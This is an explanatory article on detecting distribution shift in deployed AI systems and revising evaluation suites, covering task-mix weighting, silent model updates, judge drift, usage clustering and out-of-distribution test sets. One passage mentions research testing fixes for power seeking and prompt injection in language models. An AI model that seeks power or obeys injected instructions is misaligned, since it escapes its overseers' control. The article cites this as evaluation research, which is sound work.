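# How to detect distribution shift in deployed AI systems and revise their test suites

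## Why a fixed test set stops describing a deployed system

Developers test an AI system before release on an evaluation suite, which is a collection of test items together with the rules for scoring the answers. The score is a reliable estimate of how well the system will do in use only while the test items resemble production traffic, the requests that the deployed system receives. Traffic changes, for example, when a company launches a product, a new group of customers arrives, or existing users find out what the system is good for and ask for more, but the suite stays the same. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs (or correct answers) on which developers built or tested a system and those it now encounters.

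Most of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as a diagnosis to an X-ray. It also applies to language models, with some adjustment.

### Kinds of shift

If x is an input and y is its correct answer, then p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is correct, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is correct for a given x. The joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), which also equals p(x|y) p(y). Any change in the joint distribution is a shift, and the shift's name depends on which factor changed.

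In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule linking inputs to answers, p(y|x), stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, describes a vehicle detector that learned mostly from clear daytime images and then has to work in heavy fog. Fog doesn't change which vehicles are trucks, but the detector has seen very few trucks in fog.

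In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) imagines a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months but is more common in January. This also changes p(y|x). A patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in August, so a model that learned the old base rate will tend to underestimate the probability of pneumonia.

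Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), so the same question has a new correct answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country has the most people. A benchmark from 2023 still lists China as the answer, but the correct answer is now India.

Writers define this last term differently. DataEval uses it only when p(x) stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any change in p(y|x), including the arrival of new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Real shifts often mix the kinds. When a phone company changes its tariffs, old questions about prices get new answers, and customers also send more questions about prices.

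### When only the task mix moves

For a system with several jobs, the simplest shift to picture is a change in the task mix, the share of requests that falls to each type of task. The correct answer to any given question stays the same, so this is a form of covariate shift, and its effect on the overall score is plain arithmetic. Let wₖ be the share of traffic that goes to task type k and sₖ the pass rate on that type. The overall pass rate is a weighted average:

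S = Σ wₖ sₖ, where the weights wₖ add up to 1.

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that handles billing, troubleshooting and contract questions. Over some months, contract questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to nearly a third.

| Task type | Pass rate | Share before | Points before | Share after | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 95% | 60% | 57 | 40% | 38 |
| Troubleshooting | 90% | 30% | 27 | 30% | 27 |
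| Contract | 60% | 10% | 6 | 30% | 18 |
| Overall | | 100% | 90 | 100% | 83 |

S falls from 90% to 83%, even though the model and its pass rate for each type of request are unchanged. Failures rise from 10 to 17 per 100 requests, and failures on contract questions alone rise from 4 to 12. The model would still score 90% on a test suite with the old 60/30/10 proportions.

Economists have a standard way to take such a change apart, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, motivate it with two hospitals. Mortality is lower at one of them, and a health official wants to know whether that hospital gets easier patients or gives better care. For task types, with primes marking the new period, the decomposition reads:

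S′ − S = Σ w′ₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) + Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) sₖ

The first sum is the change within tasks, and the second is the change in mix. For the support assistant, the first sum is zero and the second is −0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = −7 points. Suppose the company had also installed a better model that scored two points higher on every task. S′ would be 85%, and a dashboard showing only the overall score would show a five-point decline after an upgrade. The decomposition separates the +2 from the better model and the −7 from the change in mix. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) works through a real case of a misleading total, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The overall figures suggested a bias against women, but much of the gap came from women and men applying to different departments at different rates.

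How reliable the split is depends on how the task types are defined. If customers move from asking about notice periods to asking about liability clauses, contract questions get harder and the contract pass rate drops. The formula counts that drop as a change within the task, as though the model had got worse. Finer strata (subgroups that the team scores separately) reduce the problem but leave fewer test items in each. More elaborate statistics may not help. Quintero and colleagues show that two popular non-linear extensions of the method can attribute a difference to changed outcomes when only the population changed. A short list of separate task types, each with its own average, does not need those extensions.

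Many public benchmarks don't weight tasks by their share of traffic. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, notes that well-known suites such as GLUE and BIG-bench average roughly evenly across their tasks. He proposes weights from usage logs instead, which gives the formula above. He uses the example of a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. From this he argues that even weighting overstates a system's performance. The argument depends on the weak regions also being the large ones, which may not be the case. For the support assistant, an even average gives 81.7% in both periods. That is far too low before the shift, when the weak task was also the smallest, and nearly right afterwards only by coincidence.

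### Four causes of a changed score

A language-model score depends on more than the model and the requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution that an evaluation samples, along with the prompts. It is therefore worth separating four causes before anyone acts on a changed number. Each has a check that holds the other things still. (A judge model, in the last row, is a language model that grades another model's answers.)

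| What changed | Example in the support assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic | More customers ask about contracts | Compare task shares, then pass rates task by task |
| The model or its settings | The provider swaps the model behind an unchanged name | Run old test items again with the same grader |
| The correct answers | The company shortens its notice period | Compare stored answers with current facts |
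| The grader | A new judge model marks the answers | Grade saved answers a second time |

A change in traffic is the only cause that cannot affect a fixed suite's score. The suite's score stays at 90% while the score on sampled live requests falls to 83%.

**The model or its settings.** A company that rents a model from a provider may never be told that it has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change without a new version name: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), the safety classifiers, and the routing of requests between models. The paper examines nine providers from the outside. All nine offer dated or versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is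 the one it evaluated.

It is harder to say how often silent changes happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but the researchers had no ground truth to confirm them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes an early and much larger case, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 under the same version name. That measure counts only code that runs exactly as the model returns it, so a change in formatting could account for some of the drop.

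Changes to the settings around a model can make a deployed system worse even when the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a run of complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, shipped a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Customers who used the models directly through the API saw no change. Because the three changes affected different parts of the traffic on different dates, together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop from the system prompt line.

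The correct answers to test questions can change after a test set is written. Jiang and colleagues compared five popular factual benchmarks with facts they retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among items whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% were out of date, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate because human reviewers found about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers accurate. Outdated answers penalise models with more current knowledge. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 24% of the time-sensitive items and was marked wrong. Outdated answers can also hide mistakes. If a support assistant and its test suite both use last year's notice period, the assistant's score stays high while customers get wrong answers.

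Teams often replace the judge model that grades their tests when a newer version comes out. The newer version is not always stricter, although that is a common assumption. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge was stricter on specially constructed cases, but the difference on the ordinary pool was small enough to be chance. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Someone looking only at its average score would have concluded that it was somewhat lenient. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and it could still tell good work from bad on code review. Scores can be recalibrated if the new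 judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, but everything has to be scored again if the ranking changes. A judge that can no longer tell good work from bad on a task can't be used for that task.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a standing control in which the team keeps a fixed set of human-scored answers and has the current judge re-score some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect those old answers, so if the gap between judge and human scores moves by more than chance, the judge has changed. In trials with a real version change of the judge, the method identified it in all 60 runs. However, when the product monitor and the control raise alarms close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, and the team has to fix the judge before it can find out whether the product also got worse.

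### Out of distribution, relative to what?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in some reference set, so the term means little until we specify the set. For a classifier, the reference set is the training data, but a language model has several possible reference sets.

Pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, comes closest to the older meaning, but people outside the developer usually cannot inspect it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how such models handle unfamiliar input, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories and then giving it text with typos, which the stories should almost never contain. Nobody who deploys a commercial model can be that sure what its pretraining data lacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that broad pretraining makes many subjects less unfamiliar to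 a model, but can also make the model look robust merely because a benchmark resembles the pretraining text.

Deployers often have the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that adapts a model to a job. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) define shift as the difference between the instruction fine-tuning set and the prompts that users send after deployment. They have to use proxy measures because nobody knows the true distribution of the texts people might send. The approach suits a specialised model with its own training set, but a company that adds a system prompt to somebody else's general-purpose model may have no fine-tuning data.

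Whoever runs the tests can inspect every item in the current evaluation suite. For a general-purpose model, the suite is also the most important reference, because the model will attempt almost any request and its training data sets no clear limit on its job. The team's knowledge of the model's performance comes from the suite. Suppose customers begin asking the support assistant to draft contract amendments, and these requests reach 10% of traffic while the other tasks keep their 40/30/30 proportions among themselves. The pretraining text probably contained plenty of contract amendments, but the suite contains none, so one of the sₖ in the formula is unknown. The tested tasks contribute 0.9 × 83 = 74.7 points, so S could be anywhere from 74.7% to 84.7%. Distance from the suite shows where the team has no evidence about performance. It does not predict failure, and the model may draft amendments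 very well.

### The order of work

To fill such blanks, a team first records what users ask, because without task shares there are no weights to compare. It next prepares OOD test sets, whose items differ in a stated way from the current suite, for tasks and users it expects to meet. Writing and checking these sets takes time, so they should be ready before that traffic arrives. To detect a shift, the team then uses statistical tests to compare new traffic with a reference window, a period of past traffic. Some shifts are harmless, and a move towards billing questions would even raise the assistant's score, so the team judges the harm before it reacts.

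It then refreshes the suite with items from live traffic, and replays recent conversations through any new model before release. It expands the suite to cover new tasks, keeping some items unchanged so that old and new scores remain comparable. Finally, it may change the deployment scope, meaning the tasks, users, settings and degree of autonomy it has approved for the system. For example, it could pass the support assistant's contract questions to a person until the model scores above 60% on them.

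## Recording what users ask the system to do

To measure its task mix, a team draws a random sample of production traffic, labels each item by task type, and counts the labels. A classifier does most of the labelling, and it is often a language model prompted to assign each request to one category from a list. For the support assistant, the output for a given week is a row of shares: billing 60%, troubleshooting 30%, contracts 10%. The team should store the date, the sample size and the versions of the classifier and the category list with each row, because a change in either version can move the shares even when customers' requests haven't changed.

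Some traffic never enters the sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude but left out all business customers. A company that sells the support assistant to other firms may have clients whose agreements forbid it to store their messages. If those clients ask most of the contract questions, the measured share of contract questions will be too low. The company can at least count the requests it had to skip without reading them.

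### How accurate the shares are

The sample can be a tiny fraction of the traffic. If n independent requests give a share p, the standard error of that share is about √(p(1 − p)/n), whatever the total volume. With 400 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way for a share of 10%, and about 4.5 points for a share of 30%. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of the support assistant's requests that are about contracts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to only 12%, the company needs about 3,800 requests from each period. It needs even more if many of them come from the same conversations, because requests within a conversation tend to be about the same thing.

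Labelling large numbers of conversations is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of summarising and grouping 100,000 conversations with 2024 models at $48.81, of which $45 was for the first pass through the conversations.

A larger sample does nothing about classifier error. Suppose the true contract share is p, the classifier recognises a fraction t of contract questions, and it wrongly puts a fraction f of everything else in the same category. Then:

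observed share = t p + f (1 − p)

Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of contract questions (t) and mislabels 5% of other requests as contract questions (f). A true share of 10% then shows up as 13.5%, and a true share of 30% as 30.5%, so the dashboard shows a rise of 17 points when the real rise is 20. If people label a few hundred requests by hand, the team can estimate t and f and calculate the true share as (observed − f)/(t − f). Lipton and colleagues use a version of this correction for many categories at once. The correction works only while t and f stay the same. If customers start asking about liability clauses instead of notice periods, the classifier may recognise a smaller proportion of contract questions, which would make the corrected share wrong too.

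Anthropic had this kind of trouble in the spring of 2026, when it let three outside research groups study how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, because WildChat is skewed towards casual and creative use. The mistakes were hard to catch because nobody on the project could read the Claude conversations. A team that is allowed to read a few hundred of its own recent requests can catch such mistakes more easily by checking the answers against them, and it should repeat the check whenever the traffic changes.

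### A fixed list or discovered categories

The classifier needs categories, which a team can write in advance or let an algorithm find. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, relies largely on a list written in advance. It matches conversations to the work tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Because the list stays the same, results from different dates can be compared. For example, the January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the ten most common tasks made up 21% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November.

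A fixed list of categories can hide a new task. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will do so even with almost no evidence. In its invented example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. The remedy is an explicit "not applicable" option. Without one, a classifier for the support assistant would probably file requests to draft amendments under "contract questions". The contract share would rise, and nobody would learn that customers had started asking for a different kind of work.

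Clustering algorithms group similar requests without a preset list, so a new task can appear as a new group. However, according to Anthropic's appendix, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Small differences in the wording of the model's summaries can split one topic across several groups, while several small topics may end up in one. For example, an April run might find a group called "contract questions" with 12% of requests, and a May run might find "ending a contract early" with 7% and "changing contract terms" with 8%. Contract questions may have grown by 3 percentage points, or the algorithm may have grouped the requests differently.

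Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains. The same division works for an evaluation suite. The weights wₖ in the formula for the overall pass rate have to refer to the same tasks every month, which clusters can't guarantee. But finding tasks that the fixed categories miss requires something like clustering.

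### How Clio works

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, is the best-documented system for clustering conversations with an AI assistant. The version that Tamkin and colleagues describe works as follows.

1. A small language model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants overall. It answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
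2. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they lie close together in a 768-dimensional space.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The analysts choose k, which can run to many thousands.
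4. A larger language model names and describes each group. It sees 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name separates the group from its neighbours.
5. The larger model also arranges the groups into a hierarchy. A request for a caption to a marketing video goes under social media captions, then under social media content, then under digital marketing.
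6. Analysts browse the hierarchy or a map of the groups, and can colour the map by language, growth or other attributes.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers had supplied the 20 correct categories for the final step, so this result is better evidence of how well Clio sorts conversations than of how well it discovers categories. In a run without that help, the groups were mostly sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. When people checked groups of real conversations by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

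The names of the groups can also mislead. Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour plainly, and Anthropic's appendix notes that this can make ordinary conversations sound worse than they are. Legal guidance, for example, may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". A company that clusters contract questions should read some examples before relying on such a name.

### Privacy

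Clio has four privacy safeguards. The instructions for summarising each conversation and for describing each group both require leaving out private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A language model also did this checking, though it had been right on 98% of a set of test cases.

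Outside tests have given mixed results. According to Anthropic's appendix, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the group descriptions from the 2026 research project and could not identify any user, though they did link one group to a popular open-source program. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and concluded that layered safeguards are not enough without formal privacy guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are hard to give for a system that writes free text. It seems prudent for a company with a similar system to keep its group descriptions confidential rather than share them as anonymous data.

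The safeguards also delay the discovery of new tasks. If a company samples 5,000 conversations and discards groups smaller than 50, it won't see a new task until that task makes up 1% of the sample. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the size limit and the final audit, and lets only a small number of staff see the results.

### The share left in "other"

An "other" category makes a fixed list much more useful. If 3% of the support assistant's requests normally fall into it and that share rises to 8%, customers are probably asking for something the list does not cover. The team can then run a clustering algorithm on those requests alone, which is quicker than clustering everything and produces fewer groups to read. If a new group is still there after a few weeks, the team adds it to the list. The team should also relabel its older samples with the new list, or the new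 task will seem to have started when it was added.

A rise in "other" can have more ordinary causes, such as spam or a new version of the classifier. To rule out the classifier, the team can run the current version on an old sample and check whether the category shares match the original ones.

A low "other" share is weaker evidence that the list is complete. Requests to draft contract amendments share most of their vocabulary with contract questions, so a classifier may never put them in "other". It is therefore worth occasionally clustering the requests in each large category and having a person read a random handful.

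### Requests, conversations, users or sessions

The task mix depends on what the team counts. So far, the support assistant's shares have been shares of requests. Suppose a billing conversation averages two requests, a troubleshooting conversation three and a contract conversation six.

| Task type | Requests, before | Requests, after | Conversations, before | Conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
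| Billing | 60% | 40% | 72% | 57% |
| Troubleshooting | 30% | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| Contract | 10% | 30% | 4% | 14% |

Both sets of figures are correct, but they have different uses. A pass rate for single answers needs weights by request, while a pass rate for whole conversations, which measures whether the customer's problem was solved, needs weights by conversation. If the company mixes up the two, its overall score will be wrong even when every individual measurement is right. Counting users is a useful further check, because thousands of requests from one customer's automated script can look like a trend.

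The sampling method can change the unit without anyone noticing. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and then kept one copy of each conversation, which favours long conversations. In others, they sampled conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of selection regardless of length. Labelling whole conversations can also miss some requests. Anthropic estimates in an appendix that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group. A customer who asks about a bill and then about cancelling would be counted under only one of those topics.

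Agents make the choice harder. An agent carries out a task over many steps, often with tools, so one instruction from a person can lead to many calls to the model. Anthropic (2026) explains in *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into small API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Coding therefore grew as a share of API traffic, but the extra traffic was spread over many task categories, and the share of the ten most common tasks hardly changed.

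Counting human messages has the opposite fault, because it makes agents seem to do very little. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that people went through a median of 13 rounds with Claude to produce a blog post or article in its chat product or in Cowork, which also handles longer agent tasks. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human message.

Anthropic says it changed its methods in June because of the growth of these long sessions, since chat transcripts no longer show everything that people do with AI. Among other changes, it added a classifier that labels each conversation by its output, such as a document, an explanation or an app. The classifier has more than 30 categories and found an output in 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork. For an agent, it probably makes the most sense to label each session by its goal or result. It also helps to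 record how much computation each session takes. Among work conversations, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while those that produced an explanation typically used about a fifth as many.

### How Claude's task mix moved

The Economic Index is a rare public record of how a task mix changes over time. For the March edition, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of them, down from 24% in November 2025. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. A test suite built around November's ten most common tasks would have covered 24% of the traffic that month and at most 19% in February.

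The mix of uses changed for several reasons. Some coding work moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code and other products that use the API. New users also arrived, and PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes many of them to a Super Bowl advertising campaign. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The mix can therefore change even if no user changes their habits.

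Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, which suggests that the proportions of tasks changed more than the range did. But O*NET's task list describes paid work, and much of the growth was in personal use, where new kinds of tasks would be hard to detect with that list.

These figures can't replace a company's own measurements, because the mix of requests varies a great deal between products. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on Claude's traffic and on two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the limits of the models. Products from the same company can differ too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, from November 2026, reports that, in a study of 207,049 sessions, data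 analysis made up 33.7% of research use in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code.

### Seasons and trends

School holidays account for some, but not all, of the fall in coursework. According to PPC Land, coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break in early February and by 5 points where schools were in session. A team that removed coursework items from its test suite in February might have wanted to restore some of them a few weeks later.

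Until March, each edition of the index used a sample from a single week. A full week includes one weekend, so the weekly cycle doesn't distort comparisons between samples. But a one-week sample also hides that cycle, and the week may fall in an unusual part of the year. For the June edition, Anthropic began sampling a small share of conversations every day so that it could track usage by day and hour.

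The swings were large. Personal use in chat and Cowork rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Tasks from better-paid occupations made up a larger share of work requests on nights and weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed at about that level on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A one-week sample ending on 15 April would have put the tax share at three times the May average even if the other five days had been ordinary.

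The support assistant would have its own cycles. Billing questions probably peak just after invoices go out, and contract questions when annual contracts come up for renewal. If the company compares a Monday with a Sunday, or renewal month with the month before, it may find a shift that reverses by itself. Comparing the same days of the week removes the weekly cycle, and comparing with the same month a year earlier removes most of the yearly one, provided the category list and the classifier haven't changed in between. A company with only a few months of records can't separate a seasonal change from a trend, but it can mark invoice dates, renewals and other known events on its charts and check whether the share of contract questions falls after renewal month.

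## Building test sets for tasks and users not yet seen

A team can compare its evaluation suite with a record of past traffic to see which tasks the suite leaves out. It can also list tasks that customers will soon start asking for because the company is about to launch a product or sign a client in a new country. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set lets the team measure performance on these tasks before the traffic arrives. Ideally, its items differ from those in the suite in only one respect. If they differ in task, language, length and type of customer at once, the team can't tell which difference caused a low score.

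*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) follows a strict version of this rule. To check whether fixes for known faults in language models would hold up on new material, the researchers required each held-out test to probe the same fault as the development set but use a different distribution. For power seeking, they held out some games from a text-based benchmark. For hallucination, they used a different dataset. For prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), they switched to a format in which the model works as an agent. The support assistant's team could likewise keep the task, such as answering questions about notice periods, and change only the client whose contract the questions concern.

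### Four ways to split

| Split | Example for the support assistant | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Develop on requests up to June, test on July's | The combined effect of whatever changed in between | Which change mattered, and events with no precedent |
| User group | Hold back every request from one client | Dependence on the habits of existing customers | Groups unlike any in the logs |
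| Region | Hold back every request from one country | Trouble with local language, law or products | Which of these caused the trouble |
| Task type | Test requests to draft contract amendments | The pass rate on a new kind of work | Tasks that nobody foresaw |

Splitting the data by time is easiest, since every log has dates. But data from July is a poor guide to September if a product launches in September and none did in July.

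Splits by user group and region need to keep each user's requests on one side. Otherwise near-copies end up on both sides, and the new set partly repeats the old one. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, encountered this problem while building a library-cataloguing benchmark from model-written documents. In a pilot, eight models each wrote documents from the same 600 briefs. A random split by document left 598 briefs with versions on both sides, and a split by brief left none. In a support log, the equivalent of a brief is a customer's template or automated script.

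If a company has no fine-tuning data to hold out, it can keep the test items away from the people who write the system prompt and out of any examples in the prompt.

Four task types, five client groups and three regions make 60 combinations, so a test set with 30 items for each would need 1,800 items. Most teams will have to pick the few combinations that are likely given their sales and product plans.

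WILDS (2021) is a well-known collection of datasets with such splits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes three of its image tasks. In one, models learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then classify images from 2016 to 2018, and are scored on their accuracy in the world region where they do worst. In the other two, the test images come from wildlife cameras or hospitals absent from the training data. Wild-Time (2022) splits five datasets, including yearbook portraits and news headlines, by date alone.

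### Where the items come from

Real requests that the team holds back have the typos, odd wording and missing details of actual customers, but they only cover users and tasks already in the logs. A company that expects a large insurance client could hold back the requests of a small one it already serves.

A second option is to collect new items by the procedure that produced the old ones. ImageNet-V2 (2019) did this for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. It followed the original process closely, but models still scored substantially lower on the new images. Bommarito cites a similar case in mathematics, where some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a fresh set of problems built to match the older GSM8K. A rebuilt set is a good check on whether a high score depended on the particular items in the old set, but it covers only the same tasks.

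Scores can also be lower on a rebuilt set because the items are harder or the scoring is different. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, therefore compares the drop in the agents' scores with the drop for a fixed reference design. On a task about a concrete multistorey building, the agents' reward dropped by 0.107 more than the reference design's between the development and hidden sets (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The support team could ask two experienced colleagues to answer both the old and the new items. If their scores drop as much as the assistant's, the new items are probably just harder.

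Items that are new to the suite may still closely match the model's training data. Researchers studying *soft contamination*, in which test items appear in the training data in different words, searched the training corpus of the open model Olmo 3 and found same-meaning duplicates for 76% of one set of programming problems and for all of another. The usual filters miss these duplicates because they look for matching strings of words, and training on them raised scores by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments. Separate benchmarks can also share items. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports about 100 identical pairs between GSM8K and ToolQA. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, found that small models did better on benchmarks whose words were closer to those of their pretraining data. These findings favour questions about the company's own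 contract terms over questions borrowed from a public legal benchmark.

Transforming existing items takes little work, because the correct answer usually stays the same or changes in a known way. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a model's accuracy before and after ten transformations. On a task about prices, a new currency format lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, while typos lowered it to 80%. On a task about who received something in a sentence, changing the language lowered it from 98% to 83%, and rephrasing the template lowered it to 71%. On another task, longer prompts lowered it by only one point. Because the effects vary this much, a team can't test one transformation and assume that the others will lower accuracy by a similar amount. Rewording also can't produce items for a new task, such as turning a billing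 question into a request to draft an amendment.

If nobody has requested a task yet, someone has to write the test items for it. Staff who know the business can base them on a launch plan, a new client's contract, or requests that colleagues already handle by phone. Language models can write them for much less money, but the results tend to be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new items were often valid under the original guidelines, but they were less challenging for models than the human-written ones. Bommarito compared SHELF's machine-written documents with real book passages and catalogue records, mainly using embedding models. The rankings were similar, but the absolute scores did not carry over. Model-written contract requests might therefore help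 a company choose between two assistants, but the pass rate on them should not go into the formula for the overall pass rate, because it would probably be too high.

### When the old score predicts the new one

A separate OOD set is less valuable when a model's score on the old suite predicts its score on the new tasks, as it often does for image classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested them on data like their training data and on data from a different distribution. They plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy against the other.

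For most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 across 219 models, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved the model along the line. The axes use a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so an increase from 98% to 99% accuracy takes up about eleven times as much of the axis as an increase from 50% to 51%.

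The lines did not follow the diagonal, so accuracy on the new data usually differed from accuracy on the old test, even when the ranking of models hardly changed. A team could often have used the old test to pick the best model, but it still needs new data to estimate how often that model will fail, with results from at least enough models to locate the line.

The pattern had exceptions, which testers could not have identified from the old scores alone. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the old data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to small photographs also broke the pattern. On the wildlife images, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

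A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of items on which it is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets of OOD data on which the models with better old scores did worse. For chest X-rays from an unseen source, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total. A reversed subset covered about half the items in a dataset of online comments, but only 6% in a dataset of sketches. To check that the search had not found reversals by luck, the researchers tested the subsets on models left out of the search. They also tested randomly chosen subsets, which kept the positive correlation.

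Ordinary averages can also hide differences between strata. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two fake-news detectors that average 91.58% and 91.63% on a Chinese dataset but score 86.96% and 89.66% in their worst subject areas. A third detector averages 88.65% but ranges from 75% on science to 97% on military news. An OOD set should therefore have a separate score for each stratum, like the main suite.

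Language models differ in their training data far more than the image classifiers did. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to study how performance on one dataset relates to performance on another. Changing the pretraining data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the model's size or architecture had little effect. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability, rather than accuracy, and the two can differ. One model's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the expected curve even though the model never answered them better than chance. Still, a company that has learned how old and new scores relate for one provider's models should check that relationship again before applying it to another provider's models.

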